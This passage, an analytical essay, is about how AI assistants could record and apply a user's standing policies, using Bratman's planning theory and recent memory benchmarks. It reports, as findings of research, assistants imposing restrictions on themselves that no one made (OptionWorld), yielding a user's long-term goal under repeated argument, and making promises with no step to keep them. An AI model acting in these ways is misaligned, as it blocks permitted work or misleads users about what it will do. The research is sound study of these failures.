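In 1988, Bratman, Israel and Pollack published a belief-desire-intention architecture, a design for a program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. One component finds new options for carrying out the program's existing plans, and another detects opportunities and threats when its surroundings change. A compatibility filter checks each option against the current plans, and the program normally considers only the options that fit. An override runs alongside the filter. When an incompatible option triggers it, the program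 reopens the conflicting part of the plan and compares it with the new option.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has decided to replace the tube in a faulty display and has brought a new one. On arrival, it finds that the only problem is the contrast setting. Adjusting the contrast is far cheaper than replacing the tube, so Rosie does well to reconsider. Suppose instead that the old tube can be repaired. Rosie compares the costs and decides to repair it, which is slightly better than replacing it, but the comparison takes so long that Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and go on to its next job.

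The override should be more sensitive when the stakes are higher. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider when it finds an alternative to replacing one. If two types of tube hardly differ, it should usually fit the one it brought.

*Planning Agents* identifies PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, as the first implemented belief-desire-intention system. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 formal theory of commitment, an agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that it cannot achieve it, or that its reason for the goal no longer holds. Anand Rao and Georgeff later connected such formal theories with working systems.

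*Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle 1988), first circulated as a report in 1987, came closer to Bratman's self-governing policies. Doyle used "rational self-government" to mean that an agent guides its own reasoning as well as its outward actions. It can do this directly, by deciding how much to think about something, or indirectly, by choosing "laws of thought" that shape its later automatic reasoning. Doyle also considered agents whose attitudes conflict. Until such an agent resolves the conflict, it can act rationally only in relation to some of its attitudes, and its action represents the ones it has chosen to act on. This describes Dana on Wednesday fairly well, but it leaves open which attitudes she ought to choose.

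All these programs hold plans of their own, whereas Dana's assistant has to represent hers. Rosie keeps to its own decision when it ignores a spare tube, but an assistant that ignored a request for a ticket would be holding somebody else to a decision. The assistant can use a filter to detect that the request conflicts with Dana's plans, but Dana must make the final decision about whether to override them. Bratman conjectured that different theories of stable intentions may suit artificial planners and people, so the best settings for Rosie may be a poor guide to how firmly Dana should keep to her rule.

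The assistant's promises to Dana are also distinct from her own plans and policies. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that assistants make to users, calls a promise "anchored" only if, in the same turn, the assistant takes a step that makes the promise possible to keep, such as scheduling a reminder or writing to its memory. If the assistant told Dana on Sunday that it would protect her evenings but saved nothing, its promise was empty, even if her own policy was firm.

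### What the assistant has to record

According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of saved facts and preferences to the start of each conversation. A line such as "Dana works on her thesis in the evenings" would be enough for an assistant to remind her, but not for it to tell when a reminder is out of place. The table shows a fuller record, assuming Dana gave the details on Sunday.

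| Item | Dana's entry | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Don't help me plan anything but the thesis | Treating her rule as a description of her habits |
| Scope | Weekday evenings | Objecting to a Saturday concert |
| Date | Made on Sunday, review at the end of term | Giving an old rule the same weight as a new one |
| Purpose | To finish the thesis by summer | Keeping the rule after it has lost its point |
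| Exceptions | My sister's birthday | Questioning plans she has already allowed for |
| Origin | My own idea | Mistaking the assistant's suggestion for her commitment |
| Status | In force | Applying a rule she has repealed |

The scope of a stored preference needs watching because it can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memories, describes how a stored preference for fast checkout can gradually turn into permission to skip confirming a purchase.

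The entry for origin matters because Bratman's presumption in favour of a policy lapses if the person distrusts how she formed it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked what they should do about spending, dating or careers and often adopted the commitments the AI prescribed as their own standards. If Dana's assistant had proposed the rule when she was having a bad day and she had merely said "fine", the recorded policy would be weak evidence of where she stands.

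Recording the status is better than deleting old entries. *HabitusMem* (2026), a proposed memory system, keeps a preference that the user has retracted and marks it as retracted. In one of its test cases, this lets the assistant recognise the old preference in three different wordings and avoid acting on it. The assistant could not have recognised it if the entry had been deleted. *LifeFuse-Mem* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, where a temporary instruction overwrites a permanent one. The temporary value should govern the present reply and leave the permanent value intact. So if Dana goes to the concert on Wednesday, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she has freed her Thursdays.

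### From a remark to a policy

The assistant also has to decide which remarks to record as policies. Under the annotation rules for *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember the way people like to deal with them, a sentence states a standing rule if it contains both a sign of generality, such as "from now on", and a directive or expectation. Dana's Sunday instruction qualifies because it covers weekday evenings in general and tells the assistant what not to do. "I really ought to work tonight" does neither. *MemBubble* (2026) likewise separates stable preferences from one-off requests, and keeps a time scope and a word-for-word quotation as evidence, which would let Dana check what she said.

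These tests identify the form of a policy but can't show that it organises anything. People say "from now on" easily, and the gym members who signed up for contradictory contracts had done more than say it. The assistant should treat the wording as a reason to record a provisional policy, then check whether Dana plans around it.

The assistant also needs a rule for conflicts between standing instructions and current requests. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives an example where a user asks for a summary of her email without senders' names and then asks who the sender was. The prompts in *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) give the current request priority. That is reasonable for the email, since the user clearly wants the name. But it would make Dana's rule useless, because she made the rule for evenings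 when she would ask for something else. Always giving the standing instruction priority would be worse, since she could never change her mind.

Bratman's presumption suggests a procedure between these two.

1. When the user says something general, the assistant checks whether she has laid down a rule for a recurring kind of situation. If it can't tell, it asks.
2. It saves the rule with the details in the table and reads the entry back to her.
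3. When a request arrives, it looks for policies in force that cover the situation. If the request fits them, it carries the request out.
4. If the request conflicts with a policy, it looks for a reason to set the policy aside. The reason might be a listed exception, an important fact she didn't have when she made the policy, or her own statement that she remembers the policy and wants to depart from it. If it finds one, it carries out the request.
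5. Otherwise, it mentions the policy and its purpose once and asks what she wants to do.
6. It does what she decides. If she departs from the policy, it saves this as a single exception and leaves the policy in force.
7. If she says she is dropping the policy altogether, it stops applying the policy at once, and asks her at a quieter time whether to delete the rule or restore it.
8. It raises the policy for review on the agreed date, or earlier if exceptions are piling up or the purpose seems to have gone.

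The fifth step puts only a little friction in her way, an approach that research on tools for limiting screen time gives some support. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, point out that people can easily dismiss Apple's time limits, but often get frustrated with strict blocking software that has no override and stop using it. The researchers built a YouTube app with a search-first mode and a mode that opens with recommendations. In their study, 46 people spent a week with each mode and a week with a version that let them switch between the two. The switchable version generally let them concentrate on their goals without losing the freedom to explore, and improved their sense of agency and their satisfaction.

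Three weeks is too short to show that mild friction keeps working. Lukoff and colleagues also describe earlier research on HabitLab, whose users tended to start with demanding interventions and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the demanding ones. An assistant that followed Dana's every adjustment might end up with a rule too soft to make a difference. The review in the last step would at least let her see how much the rule had loosened.

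### Inferring goals from inconsistent choices

Dana stated her policy, but people leave many of their aims unstated, and an assistant might try to infer them from behaviour. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds the preferences that best explain a person's choices. Most versions assume that people choose well apart from random slips, so an assistant using them would mistake regular lapses for preferences.

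*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for two systematic sources of error: false beliefs and inconsistent discounting of the future. In its model, a reward d steps away keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a vegetarian café at 18 and a doughnut shop on the way there at 10.

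| Where Alice is | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian café | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out, 3 steps from the shop and 5 from the café | 10/4 = 2.5 | 18/6 = 3 | Café |
| At the shop door, 2 steps from the café | 10/1 = 10 | 18/3 = 6 | Doughnuts |

Evans and colleagues call Alice a naive planner because she sets out for the café without foreseeing that she will end up eating doughnuts. Beth, a sophisticated planner with the same preferences, foresees that she would do the same and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. We can learn more from their routes than from their meals alone. If Alice had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to a nearer branch of the shop.

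The model uses such clues to infer preferences from actions. Given three trips, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also showed routes like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people who had already seen signs of a preference for the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

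A probability of 0.59 is not much to act on, and more data may not help. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to determine which choice would be best for them. An assistant therefore needs other evidence, and the obvious source is what the person says.

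The method also does not represent policies. In the model, Beth takes her detour because she predicts her own later choices, much as Ulysses did when he arranged for the ropes, even though the detour looks like the execution of a plan. The calculation does not depend on whether she decided in the morning to eat at the café, or whether she would count stopping for doughnuts as breaking a resolution. Even with a perfect version of the method, the assistant would learn Dana's desires and perhaps her values, but not which plans and policies she has settled on.

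Asking people to correct the assistant's guesses works better. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a program that takes screenshots of someone's computer use and groups what they show into actions, activities and long-term goals. Users can then rewrite, merge or remove the results. When Tempo interpreted some routine administration by one of the research team as an effort to build up her lab's community, she corrected it. After a week, the 14 participants rated 80 per cent of the goals positively for accuracy. Tempo also made confident mistakes, and one participant had to correct its inference that she was becoming a software engineer.

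Tempo preserves each user's edits exactly and prevents later inferences from changing them. This respects the user's authority over her own description, and it suits a policy she has just confirmed. But an edit she forgets will keep constraining the program until she removes it. Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from a week whether the goals are stable over months.

### How well assistants keep to what they know

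Current models follow a policy well when they are given it. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 simulated users a total of 284 standing rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Eight models first helped these users with everyday tasks and could ask about the users' preferences. Later, with the user offline, each model worked on tasks in which one of the rules determined the right action. When given the rule, the models succeeded on 82.5 to 96.7 per cent of the tasks. Without it, they succeeded on 15.0 to 23.7 per cent, partly because the researchers chose tasks in which a helpful assistant that didn't know the rule would do something else.

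The models could have asked, but rarely did. When the researchers required them to ask a question in every session, seven of the eight complied, but only 6 to 10 per cent of those models' questions were about one of the hidden rules. An assistant is therefore much more likely to follow a policy that Dana has stated than one it would have to discover.

An assistant may also store a preference and then fail to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an assistant that saved a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, and later recommended a Thai dish without considering the allergy. Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, raised the rate at which it used stored preferences from 16.3 to 54.6 per cent.

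Assistants can also abandon a user's long-term goal when the user argues against it. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting extreme workouts. A model defended the goal while a simulated user argued against it for ten rounds. The model became steadily more likely to side with the preference, especially when the user appealed to personal experience. Kelley and Riedl ran this test on only one model, which is now old. The result is still a reason for the assistant to state Dana's policy once and let her decide, rather than keep debating it with her.

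The opposite failure is to obey rules that nobody made. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six assistants manage insurance, work, housing and family matters in simulated worlds lasting 60 days. The assistants completed between 23.6 and 61.6 per cent of their tasks. Of the 1,936 classified failures, 18.9 per cent came mainly from restrictions the assistants had imposed on themselves without any basis in the task. One assistant took a rejected request to mean that it must wait for another record, saved this as a requirement, and was still waiting days later. When the researchers corrected a note that wrongly forbade contacting someone, assistants resumed the permitted inquiries and still respected genuine bans. This mistake accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the most successful assistant's failures, so it may be fairly easy to fix.

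There is much less evidence about rules that were once genuine but have lapsed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) argues that tests of long-term memory tend to assume that stored information stays valid. *Always-On Agents* found in June 2026 that no existing test of preferences credited an assistant for correctly declining to apply a preference the user no longer held. *HabitusMem* has since included a retracted preference, but retraction is the easy case because the user announces it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the rules never changed. A convincing test would follow real people for months and check whether an assistant noticed, without being told, that a policy had lapsed.

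### Using regret as evidence

Bratman thinks a person can have reason to keep a policy against her present judgment when she knows she would regret breaking it and be glad she had kept it. Dana's assistant can collect her past regrets, but it has to predict the next one. Suppose again that it has helped with eleven evenings out and that she regretted nine. If those nine were drinks with colleagues and the other two were concerts, the assistant should predict a much lower chance of regret for a concert than the overall rate of 9 in 11, though two concerts are too few to estimate how much lower.

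The record also covers only half of Bratman's condition. It shows how Dana felt after going out, but not whether she was glad when she stayed in. She may have spent some of those evenings staring at a blank page and wishing she had gone. The assistant would have to ask about both kinds of evening to compare them. Asking could also affect her answers, since someone who has to report every morning on whether she kept her rule may feel guiltier about breaking it.

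It is also hard to decide when to measure regret. *Position* (2026) lists reduced regret among the long-term outcomes that developers could aim for, and notes that several of these are measurable. A survey the next morning would be easy to run, but Bratman cares about how things look at the end of the plan. For Dana, that may be the day she submits her thesis, when she may be glad of a few concerts that she regretted at the time.

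Bratman's argument depends on what the person herself knows, so a forecast the assistant keeps to itself cannot change what is rational for Dana to do. If it tells her that she regretted nine of eleven evenings out but neither of the two concerts, she can judge whether tonight is likely to be different and whether her regrets were justified. The assistant can therefore tell her about likely regret, but the regret condition does not give it grounds to refuse her request.

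### Dana's policy on Wednesday

The assistant gets the same two messages in all four variants, so it can't tell at first which one it faces. With a policy as its target, it doesn't need to, because in each variant the thesis is the default and the request conflicts with it. Its first reply can therefore be the same each time. It might remind Dana that she asked it to keep weekday evenings for the thesis so that she could finish by summer, and ask whether she wants to make an exception.

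In the first variant, Dana still thinks she should work, so her policy and her values agree. The policy mainly makes the reminder easier to justify, because a comment on her thesis might be meddling if she hadn't asked for this help on Sunday. If she replies that she knows and wants the ticket anyway, the assistant should book it.

The policy is more useful in the second variant, where Dana's judgment has shifted, because it stays the same and gives the assistant a stable target. The assistant can add what it knows about her regrets, but it still shouldn't refuse outright, even though she told it not to help with such plans. She could buy the ticket herself in a minute, and if only the assistant's refusal kept her at home, the assistant would be managing her. If she wants something stricter, she can ask for it on a Sunday, such as an hour's wait before the assistant books anything for a weekday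 evening.

It is also useful in the fourth variant, where she thinks music and the thesis equally worthwhile and only her policy decides between them. The entry for purpose should say that she made the policy to choose between them. Otherwise, the assistant might assume that she thinks the thesis more important and remind her of a ranking she doesn't hold. If she wants to switch to music for good, she can make a new policy. The assistant can ask whether she means to do that or is about to start alternating, since alternating could easily leave her with neither a thesis nor much music at the end of the year.

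The third variant is the dangerous one, because the assistant could hold Dana to a rule she no longer believes in, and she might obey if she is tired or compliant. The date and the purpose should prompt a review, but if Dana says on Wednesday evening that her thesis is pointless, the assistant may not be able to tell whether she has lost faith in it or is tempted by a concert. The assistant can book the ticket in either case and ask again on Sunday, when there is no concert. If she restores the rule then, she was probably tempted. If she still wants to drop it, the assistant should mark it repealed and stop bringing it up.
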